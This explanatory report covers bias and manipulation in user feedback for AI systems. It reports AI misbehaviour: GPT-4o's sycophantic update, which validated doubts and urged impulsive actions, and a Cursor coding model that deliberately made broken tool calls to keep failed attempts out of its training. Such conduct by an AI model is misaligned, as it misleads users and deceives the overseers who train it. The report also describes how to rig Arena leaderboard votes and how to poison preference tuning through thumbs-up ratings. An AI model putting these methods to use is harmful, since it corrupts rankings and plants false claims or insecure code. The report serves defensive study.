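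The extremes often don't balance, and the direction of the error varies, so an operator can't assume that its own channel understates or overstates satisfaction. Müller and Sedley (2014), in *HaTS*, an account of Google's user surveys, warn that feedback forms always open to everyone over-represent people who currently have a problem. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, make a similar claim about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of language models. They cite a deployment where feedback put quality at 34% and the corrected estimate was 83%, though this is weak evidence about the size of the gap because the true quality isn't known. On a Google recommendation service, in contrast, satisfied users were more likely to answer a survey.

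Asking people for reviews recovers some of the moderate reviews that self-selection leaves out. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, found that asking made reviews less extreme and more representative. Karaman also found that requests for reviews on a company's own website reduced the average number of one-star reviews on a separate review platform, so asking on one channel can change who posts on another. Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, found that on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers, ratings from people given an incentive were less extreme than voluntary ones.

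It is less clear why moderates stay silent. The usual explanation is that they have less to gain from posting, but *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) offers a competing theory, that moderates drop out faster than people with strong opinions as time passes. If so, the timing of an operator's request matters as well as who receives it. These studies concern purchases, hotels and jobs, which people experience once or over a long period. A chatbot user may receive dozens of answers a day, and asking about each one would be too burdensome.

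### Weighting to known characteristics

Weighting is the easiest correction because it uses votes the operator already has. The operator divides users into groups, calculates the result within each group, and averages those results in proportion to each group's true share of the user base.

Suppose daily users are 20% of the assistant's users but 60% of its voters. Of the voters, 70% of daily users want shorter answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. The raw tally is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% for shorter answers. Weighting each group by its share of users counts each daily user's vote as a third of a vote and every other vote as two. The result is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, so the correction reverses the outcome.

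This is right only if, within each group, the people who vote have the same opinions as those who don't. In the milder case above, suppose that daily and occasional users are both evenly split, and that in both groups supporters vote at 1.105 times the rate of opponents. Each group's tally is then 52.5%, so the weighted average is also 52.5% and the error remains, whatever weights the operator chooses. Finer groups help only if they separate people by whatever makes supporters more likely to vote, such as annoyance, and a company's account records don't include that.

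The vaccine surveys failed in both ways. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and its weighted sample underrepresented adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook survey's method, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the difference between these two errors therefore came from how the surveys had recruited people.

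Careful matching can fail in the same way. The Cooperative Election Study, a 60,000-person US survey, draws a target sample of adults from census data and matches each one to a similar person from the polling company YouGov's volunteer panel. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found that the matched sample still under-represented Trump voters in 2024, with a *ρ* of about −0.003 after adjusting for turnout. Before that adjustment, state samples of 85 to 4,222 people were only as accurate as random samples of 12 to 27 people.

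With thumbs ratings, the hidden difference between rated and unrated answers is their quality, which is what the ratings are meant to measure. Suppose 1,000 answers on some topic receive 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. If users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers, a third of the answers were good. But if users rate 1.25% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, 80% were good, because 800 good answers and 200 bad ones would produce the same counts. Dividing the answers into narrower topics leaves the same ambiguity within each topic.

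Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. Corrections that used no outside information about response rates missed the true average by 22 to 33 points. When they supplied rough figures for how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied ones do, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points. They say an operator can get both figures from its own channel. That seems doubtful, because the two cases in the example above produce identical channel records. A small survey of users who left no rating would be a safer source.

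Weighting also adds random noise. The standard adjustment divides the number of votes by one plus the variance of the weights, after scaling them to average 1. For daily and occasional users the variance is 0.67, so 100,000 weighted votes are as noisy as 60,000 unweighted ones. That loss matters little in a large channel, but very small groups cause a bigger problem. If only 50 of 100,000 votes come from a group that makes up a tenth of all users, each of those 50 counts 200 times as much as the average vote. Analysts often cap such weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

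### Prompting a random sample of users

The operator can choose at random which users to ask for feedback instead of waiting for them to come forward. This removes much of the advantage of people who use the product constantly or feel strongly enough to look for a feedback button. It also makes it harder for an organised group to sway the results. If the operator invites 1% of users, and an association can mobilise 10,000 members, only about 100 of them would be invited.

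Google has run surveys of this kind since 2006, and Müller and Sedley describe the procedure. Google randomly assigns each user of a product to a week of the year. It samples users rather than visits, so someone who opens the product once that week is about as likely to be invited as someone who opens it fifty times. Invited users see a neutral request to help improve the product, placed where they will notice it without having to stop working. Nobody gets another invitation for 12 weeks, so at most about 8% of users can be invited in any week. A team usually aims for 400 or 1,000 completed surveys, which give margins of error of about 5 and 3 points if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

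Inviting users at random may not remove the error, because they still choose whether to respond. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied the Google recommendation service mentioned above, which showed surveys uniformly to its users. Only about 2% of the surveys were answered, and the response rate was higher where satisfaction was higher. At that rate, an operator has to prompt 50,000 people to get 1,000 answers. If half of users are satisfied and respond at 2.2%, while the dissatisfied half respond at 1.8%, the survey will show 55% satisfied, the same 5-point error as in the original vote.

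The researchers corrected for this with a more elaborate form of weighting. They trained a model to predict how likely each user was to answer a survey about a given item, and gave more weight to answers from people who had been unlikely to respond. An answer from someone with a 1% predicted chance of responding counts twice as much as one from someone with a 2% chance. They limited the most extreme weights to reduce noise. The satisfaction model trained this way was better at predicting the answers of people who were unlikely to respond, and when the service used it to rank recommendations, signs of dissatisfaction fell. But the researchers could check the predictions only against people who had answered. Applying the method to the 98% of surveys that went unanswered still requires assuming that the recorded characteristics capture everything linking satisfaction to response.

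Prompting tries users' patience, so it suits a few important questions better than routine fault-finding. It also reaches only current users, which leaves out people who have given up on the product and people affected by a system they have never used. Payment can raise response rates, but it may also attract people who answer carelessly.

### Drawing a reference panel

A reference panel can include people who don't use the product, so the operator starts by deciding who is affected. The length of a chatbot's answers affects its users, so the operator can draw the panel from a list of accounts. A rule about letters that landlords write with AI also affects tenants, so the operator needs a list that covers the general public.

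To build the panel behind the Axios–Ipsos survey, for example, Ipsos draws addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, recruits people by mail, and gives tablets and internet access to those who have none at home. Bradley and colleagues counted only 21 of these offline members among the 995 people in one wave, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point, further from the truth. An operator that recruited its panel entirely through its own app would miss such people without noticing. The panel survey should also use the feedback channel's exact wording, because a difference in wording could itself produce a gap between their results.

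The panel has to be large enough to detect the error the operator cares about. A panel with 1,000 answers has a margin of error of 3 points, so it would often miss the 2.5-point error in the milder case. The operator needs about 3,100 answers for an 80% chance of detecting that error at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 800 for a 5-point error. A panel of this size gives little detail about small groups, such as speakers of a less common language, so the operator still needs the open channel to find problems in those groups.

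Panels have non-response too. For *The Relationship between US Adults' Misconceptions about COVID-19 Vaccines and Vaccination Preferences*, the research organisation NORC invited 4,526 people who had already agreed to join its panel, and 1,027 (22.7%) completed the survey. At that rate, 3,100 answers would take nearly 14,000 invitations. *Barriers to vaccine acceptance in the adult population of mainland Finland, 2021* reports a 20.6% response from 10,105 people, with young people, less educated people and those living outside cities underrepresented.

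If 22.7% of the people invited to such a panel respond and 52% of them want shorter answers, then supporters make up 12% of everyone invited if all the nonrespondents disagree, and 89% if they all agree. Neither extreme is plausible, but only assumptions about the nonrespondents can narrow the range. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate and found that 29 differed from it by more than chance would explain, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34. A panel is still a better benchmark than an open vote because the operator knows whom it invited, can send reminders and can compare those who answered with those who didn't. Its result is still an estimate, and the operator should publish the response rate with it.

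If the panel is sound, its answers should count for much more than their number suggests, as Meng generally advises for small, high-quality data. In the milder case, the channel's 100,000 votes are only as accurate as 400 random answers, so the most accurate blend with an unbiased panel of 1,000 gives the panel 1,000/1,400, or 71%, of the weight.

The operator can also use one panel to correct later votes. Chooi took the average *ρ* for Trump voters from the 2016 election, applied it to the unweighted 2024 survey, and cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. For a yes-or-no vote, the ratio of the two sides' response rates is easier to use. If a panel finds opinion evenly split while the channel shows 52.5% in favour, the ratio is 0.525/0.475, or 1.105. If the channel later shows 60% in favour on the same question, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Dividing by 1.105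 gives corrected odds of 1.357, or 57.6% support.

This correction assumes that supporters and opponents still respond in the same proportions as when the panel was taken. Chooi attributes the success of the 2024 correction to the similarity between the two elections, and warns that it may not last. A feedback channel can change much faster than an electorate, so the operator needs a new panel after moving the feedback button, after many new users join, or when a campaign begins.

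## Calculating how many votes move a rating or a ranking

Self-selection distorts a channel unintentionally, but an operator also needs to know how easily a group could change the result on purpose. In the hypothetical vote, 55,000 users want shorter answers and 45,000 don't. A group that opposes the change could tie the vote by adding 10,000 votes against it, equivalent to 0.1% of the assistant's 10 million users.

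In general, if an option has a share *p* of *n* votes, the number of extra votes that would raise its share to *q* is

*k* = *n*(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

Here that is 100,000 × 0.05/0.5 = 10,000. If existing voters switched sides instead, half as many people, 5,000, would tie the vote, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula. If only 2,000 people vote on a question and split the same way, 200 extra votes are enough, even if the product has millions of users. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation for every result it acts on, including results for a single language or feature.

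### How drop-out helps a campaign

In the first week, the 10,000 extra votes only produce a tie. But suppose that casual voting falls by 10% a week, nobody replaces the people who leave, and all 10,000 campaigners keep voting. After *t* weeks, the campaign's share of the votes is

10,000/(10,000 + 100,000 × 0.9ᵗ)

By week 12, only 28,243 casual votes remain, so the campaign casts 26% of the total. Since 45% of the casual voters still agree with it, its option gets 12,709 casual votes plus the campaign's 10,000, and leads with 59% of the 38,243 votes.

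| Weeks since the campaign began | Campaign's share, no newcomers | Support for its option, no newcomers | Support, 5,000 newcomers a week | Support, 10,000 newcomers a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| 8 | 19% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| 12 | 26% | 59% | 52% | 50% |

New casual voters limit what the campaign can gain. If 10,000 join each week, they replace everyone who leaves and the vote stays tied. If 5,000 join, casual voting settles at about 50,000 a week, and support for the campaign's option levels off at 54%. If none join, support keeps rising towards 100%. The steady flow of first-time posters on Reddit's ChatGPT forum suggests that assuming no newcomers is pessimistic for a popular product.

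The example also assumes that casual voters on both sides leave at the same rate, that newcomers hold the same views as the people they replace, and that no rival campaign forms. Campaigners may lose interest too. If 5% of them leave each week and no one who leaves is replaced, their option leads with 54% in week 12 instead of 59%.

The result also depends on how the operator adds up the votes. Pooling all the weekly tallies up to week 12 would put the option at 53%, and counting only each person's latest vote would leave it at 50%. But both methods still include the votes of people who have left.

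### Attacks on reviews, and what the remedies cost

The best-documented cases of brigading involve online reviews. Businesses are often easy targets because most have few reviews and high averages. Suppose a restaurant has 200 reviews averaging 4.4 stars. A one-star review is 3.4 stars below that average, while a five-star review is only 0.6 above it. Adding 35 one-star reviews would pull the average down to 3.9, and restoring it to 4.4 would then take 199 five-star reviews.

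In June 2018, the owner of the Red Hen, a restaurant in Virginia, asked the White House press secretary to leave. Thousands of reviews then appeared on Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, many from people who had never eaten there. In such cases, Yelp posts a warning, removes reviews that react to the news, and sometimes temporarily blocks new reviews, including those from customers who had a bad meal.

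Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, stopped taking audience comments on unreleased films in February 2019, after hostile comments piled up before the release of *Captain Marvel*. Later that year it introduced an audience score that counts only ratings from people whose ticket purchase it can confirm. This excludes people who haven't seen the film, but also honest viewers who paid in a way the site can't check.

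Steam, an online shop for computer games, lets people review a game only if they have it on their account. Owners can still organise review campaigns. In March 2019, Valve, which runs Steam, announced that it would leave "off-topic" bursts of reviews out of a game's score. Software looks for unusual activity and Valve's staff investigate it. They treat a burst as off-topic if they consider its subject unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. Valve classed complaints about copy protection and licence agreements as off-topic, while accepting that some players care about them.

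If the staff decide that a burst is off-topic, the score excludes every review from that period, including those by people who knew nothing about the campaign. The reviews stay visible, and shoppers can choose to see a score that includes them. Valve argued that its staff could not read every review, and that the score would remain accurate because most bursts are short.

The same rule would work poorly in the invented vote. Excluding the first week would discard ten ordinary votes for every campaign vote, and if the campaign voted every week, there would be no normal period to use instead. It is also difficult to judge what is off-topic. In May 2024, players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews of the game *Helldivers 2* within days, after Sony said they would need an account on its own network. Sony did not offer accounts in many countries where people had bought the game, so the complaint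 was relevant to whether some buyers could play, and Sony dropped the requirement. An AI company could face a similar judgment if users protested against a price rise by clicking thumbs-down on good answers.

Sellers also pay for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Ratings and review counts rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

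Filters can hide bought reviews, but it is hard to know how many honest ones they hide too. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) found that Yelp's filter had hidden about 16% of the reviews of Boston restaurants they studied. They used the hidden reviews as a stand-in for fakes because nobody had a list of the actual fakes, which also meant nobody could tell how many of the hidden reviews were honest.

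### When one early vote brings others

The formula for *k* assumes that extra votes don't influence anyone else. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this assumption in *Social Influence Bias*, an experiment on a news-sharing site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave about 100,000 new comments an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote, or no vote. The upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

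The upvote effect also varied by subject. It appeared for politics and business, for example, but not for general news, so an operator can't multiply every extra vote by a fixed amount. The operator can remove the effect by hiding the running score until a person has voted, but readers then lose a quick way to find the most useful comments.

This matters for a standing comment form where people can endorse each other's comments, but much less for thumbs buttons, which normally show no total. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model's reputation shouldn't sway voters unless they recognise its style.

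### Moving a model up a public ranking

A model's place on Arena is worth money. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the site's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Outsiders can also profit by betting on the rankings. The market on Struct's *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31* page had a volume of $447,000, and the highest Arena score on the last day of 2025 decided who won.

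The formula for *k* gives a rough estimate of how many votes a model needs to move up the ranking. On Arena's scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests, so a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 votes against equally strong opponents. It needs about 590 extra wins to raise its win rate to 51.4%. A newly listed model with only 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, needs about 30.

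Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) obtained similar figures by simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They worked with the developers of the site, then called Chatbot Arena, and used about 1.7 million past votes. A manipulator must first identify which anonymous model wrote an answer, and the researchers could do this for a chosen model more than 95% of the time. Their simulated manipulator voted only when it classified an answer as the target model's. With 129 models and two in each contest, any one model appears about once in 65 contests, so the manipulator had to go through far more contests than it voted in.

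| Move in the simulated ranking | Votes the model already had | Manipulated votes needed | Contests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers say it takes roughly a thousand votes to change a model's ranking. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than that. But moving GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125 votes, and it had by far the most votes of the five.

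*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the contests that this method wastes. All the scores in a Bradley-Terry ranking depend on one another, so a vote can help a model that isn't in the contest. If a model's closest rival loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the model may overtake it. In simulations that also used about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Min and colleagues count every contest as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the tens of thousands of contests in the table.

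With 20,000 manipulated votes, their method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only on the target. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. These tests assumed that the manipulator always knew which models were answering. A more realistic test with imperfect recognition produced an average gain of 3 to 5 places on a smaller ranking of 25 models. The main tests also promoted small models such as Vicuna-7B, and rising ten places in the middle of a crowded ranking may be easier than rising one place at the top.

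The latest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), supports that suspicion. It used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models and found that the easiest models to promote by voting sat just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores. Raising a model two or three places took under 2% of the votes, or about 2,000. Counting every contest, the result from Huang, Nasr and colleagues is close to that, at 2.6% (45,000 of 1.7 million).

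The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so if the pattern continues, rising two or three places would take up to about 100,000 votes. Arena's coding and search rankings have closer to 100,000 votes each and are much easier to move. Splitting results into many small categories reduces the number of votes needed to manipulate each one.

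### Changing a ranking with sincere votes, or with none

Fleisig and colleagues also showed that people can move a ranking without voting dishonestly. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can ask all their questions in that language and vote for the answers they prefer. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th this way, and as few as 500 added contests could change a model's rank. A filter for dishonest votes would not detect this. Supporters who do this are deliberately creating participation bias, since the ranking would shift in the same way if many speakers of that language happened to join.

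Developers can also influence rankings by choosing which models to submit. In the same simulations, adding copies of a carefully chosen competitor raised a model by as many as 15 places. Combining this with selected questions raised one model by 45 places.

Publishing only the best of several private variants can also give a company a large advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Suppose all 27 had been equally good and each had received 1,000 votes against equal opponents. The margin of error on each score would be about 22 points, and the highest-scoring variant would be rated about 22 points too high on average, by luck alone. New votes after release should remove most of that advantage. The paper also criticised the site for showing companies' closed models to voters more often than open ones. LMArena, as the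 site was called by then, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often regardless of who made them.

A ranking can be so close that a few votes decide it without any manipulation. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two changed which model ranked first. In both of those votes, the model originally in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

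This result shows that the order of the top two meant very little, but not how many votes an attacker would need, because an attacker can't delete other people's votes. The researchers found the same fragility in professional basketball results, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. MT-bench, a test in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Before acting on a ranking, an operator can run this check and treat models as tied if removing a handful of votes would change their order.

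### Raising the price of an attack

No defence makes manipulation impossible, since a rich enough group can hire real people to vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore judge defences by how much they add to this sum:

total cost = number of accounts × cost per account + number of actions × cost per action + cost of recognising the models

They estimated the last item at $440. Without defences, one account can do everything at almost no cost per action, so the total cost is about $440. Limiting each account to 100 contests would force a manipulator who needs 45,000 contests to obtain 450 accounts. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, though it may also change who votes and what they ask.

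The researchers also suggest ignoring or giving less weight to questions that someone has asked before. They estimate that preparing a new question costs about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 contests. That figure is probably too high, because Min and colleagues' recognition method still worked on new questions without further training. The rule would also penalise honest people who ask common questions.

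Filtering out surprising votes has a more serious drawback, because it also removes honest votes. Min and colleagues tested a rule that discards a vote for the weaker model when the stronger model's expected win rate is above a threshold. Even with the threshold at 70%, manipulators gained six or seven places. At that threshold, if one model is expected to beat another 75% of the time, the rule discards the votes of the quarter of honest voters who prefer the weaker model. This would make it hard for a weak model's rating to reflect a real improvement.

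Statistical tests can identify accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's, but manipulators can use the public scores to make their votes look ordinary. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that adding noise to the published scores made these manipulators easier to detect. Adding more noise improved detection further but made the published ranking less reliable.

The safeguards on TTS Arena, a site that ranks speech-generating models, have greater drawbacks than most. Voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old. They can type their own sentences, but only votes on fresh sentences that the site supplies at random affect the ranking. These rules stop voters from choosing sentences that favour one model, but they also exclude newcomers and prevent the ranking from reflecting what people want the models to read aloud.

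### Arena's defences and present state

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their study, Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and checks for malicious users. It was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors. Its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking at the time. All three teams that simulated manipulation used past votes rather than the live ranking, so their figures don't show how many manipulated votes would get past Arena's defences.

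Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site later began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, in September 2025. In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and the rankings changed very little. That is mildly reassuring, although a filter can't correct for manipulation it fails to detect. In March it limited votes on videos to the person who had written the prompt. Other members of its chat community could previously vote too, so the change excluded honest voters as well as any organised group.

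A change Arena made in May 2026 may make manipulation harder as a side effect. Arena had already been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two random models, and it now counts those votes. A manipulator can't choose which chats become contests. The new votes had their own biases, including a preference for the answer on the left, so Arena adjusted its calculations to remove them. Since June, Arena has also published a separate ranking of AI agents based on user behaviour, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. This ranking depends less on deliberate votes, but a determined manipulator could imitate those actions too.

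Arena has meanwhile grown into a much larger business. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), and it says it has tens of millions of visitors a month. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations and look for suspicious patterns in the votes it releases, but they can't check the votes it keeps private.

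## Checking what user feedback does to a model trained on it

Ratings used in preference tuning change how a model answers everyone, including on subjects that few people rated, whereas a manipulated ranking misleads only the people who consult it. To find out what that change will be, an operator has to train the model and examine how it behaves, because counting votes and comparing raters with other users won't show it. Honest ratings need this check as much as hostile ones do, and the best-known failure so far involved ordinary users clicking on answers they liked.

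### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what followed. The updated model flattered users. OpenAI says in a longer account that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

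The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. In its first account, OpenAI said its mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback.

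Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the effects of several changes can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the comparison 0.04 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.06, and any two leave it ahead by 0.02. All three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so training favours flattery whenever the two compete. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each real change contributed, and called its explanation an early assessment.

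Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but none of the release tests measured it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

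No group organised these ratings, and participation bias may not explain the failure. OpenAI's A/B tests also measure patterns of use, including among people who never rate a response, and the overall result was still favourable. A reference panel asked to choose between the two versions might well have chosen the flattering one. With better sampling, an operator learns what more people like at the moment they are asked, which was probably the wrong thing to measure here.

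OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let some users opt in to trying new versions early. Those early users would be volunteers, so their reactions would need the same checks for self-selection as any other feedback. A more useful promise was to block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely. In April, the testers' unease was the only warning that OpenAI reported, and no rule allowed it to block the release.

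### High ratings for conversations that may harm the user

Evidence from a different model suggests that GPT-4o was not an isolated case. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. An AI model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its labels were within one step of a human's.

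Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation, consistently across subjects. Ratings fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had actually made a distorted value judgement or acted against their own values. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings.

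An operator could therefore ask for ratings again after a week or two, when people have had time to regret a message they sent on the model's advice. Later ratings would not help detect false beliefs, since people who hold them don't know anything went wrong. The evidence that people change their minds later is also weaker than it looks, because the classifier often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings.

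The study can't show that users would have preferred a less risky answer, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody rated an alternative. Disempowerment potential is also not the same as harm. In one of the study's invented examples, a tired and hungry user with a report due asks the model to decide what they should do next. Two responses both recommend eating first, but one gives firm instructions and the other hands the decision back to the user. A preference model, which predicts which answers people favour and serves the same purpose as a reward model, scored the firm response 0.838 and the other −0.139. The researchers count the firm response as disempowering, but many people would also prefer it.

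Anthropic's preference model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so its scores reflected more than users' ratings. Picking the responses it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers on 360 invented prompts designed to invite them. Training on this broader target seems to prevent most of the increase in disempowering answers that raw ratings would cause, but it doesn't make such answers less common. The grader that labelled the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

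Cursor is more optimistic about learning from live users. It argues that people trying to get work done are hard to fool, so each flaw in the reward effectively becomes a bug report. For example, Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its coding model made an invalid tool call (a request to read a file or run a command). The model learned to make broken calls deliberately on some tasks, which kept those attempts out of its training data, and Cursor changed the training in response. This kind of correction works when failure is obvious, as when a programmer's command doesn't run, but users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain about it.

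### Planting a false claim with ratings

A hostile user can exploit the same process. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary account, who can choose what to ask and how to rate the answers but can't write the answers or alter the training data directly. The attacker prompts the model so that it produces a false statement some of the time, and gives that statement a thumbs-up when it appears. The developer later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

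Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained it with KTO, a method that learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. "Poisoned" examples are those that reward the attacker's answer.

| What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Kind of test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
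| Belief in an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean ones | Multiple choice | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | Not reported | 53% |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | Not reported | 60% |

The multiple-choice tests had two options, so a model that guessed would score 50%. A result of 51% means that the model no longer reliably chose the correct answer, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned the false one. The results of 65%, 73% and 81% are stronger evidence that it had learned the attacker's claim. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer that relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

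The results for false facts were much less alarming when the researchers asked open-ended questions. Asked about the invented animal or the financial news, the model answered from its earlier training, even after training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. An attacker who needs to supply half of all ratings poses little threat to a popular product.

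Insecure code was the exception. In 60% of open-ended answers, the model wrote programs that did not check whether they were connecting to the genuine website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to make it accept a new fact. If so, the most worrying attacks are those that strengthen existing bad behaviour. Models already tend to flatter users, which may partly explain why ordinary ratings could increase flattery in GPT-4o.

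The training method also mattered. The researchers repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred. The multiple-choice figure fell to 11%, and 5% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. They describe the two methods' effects as comparable, but the multiple-choice result is far smaller with DPO. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also used DPO, with 10% of its preference pairs poisoned to make a model criticise AI unprompted. The preferences the model learned carried over only partly to the answers it wrote.

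Nobody has shown that the attack works on a commercial assistant. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, to produce the attacker's statement in 43% of trials, but they couldn't train it on the resulting ratings. A company may filter its feedback, give it a small weight or combine it with other reward signals, and outsiders can't tell how much protection these measures provide.

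### Why the number of examples can matter more than their share

In the false-news tests, the attack's success rate fell by only 8 points when the share of poisoned examples fell from 10% to 1% while their number halved. Extra votes in a poll have much less effect, because every vote addresses the same question and counts against the others. Adding 100 votes to the 100,000 in the invented poll on shorter answers would move the result by less than 0.1 points.

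Training data covers thousands of questions. If 100 coordinated ratings all concern one stock index, while 10,000 ordinary ratings concern recipes, homework and travel, the ordinary ratings contain almost nothing that contradicts the false claim. As a rough approximation, suppose each of *k* coordinated ratings pushes the model towards the claim by an amount *g*, and each of *n* other ratings pushes it by an average of *c*:

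total push = *kg* + *nc*

If many people rate answers on the same subject and favour the truth, *c* is negative, and enough honest ratings will outweigh the campaign. If nobody else rates that subject, *c* is close to zero and *n* hardly matters. Hillel and colleagues propose much the same explanation but haven't tested it directly.

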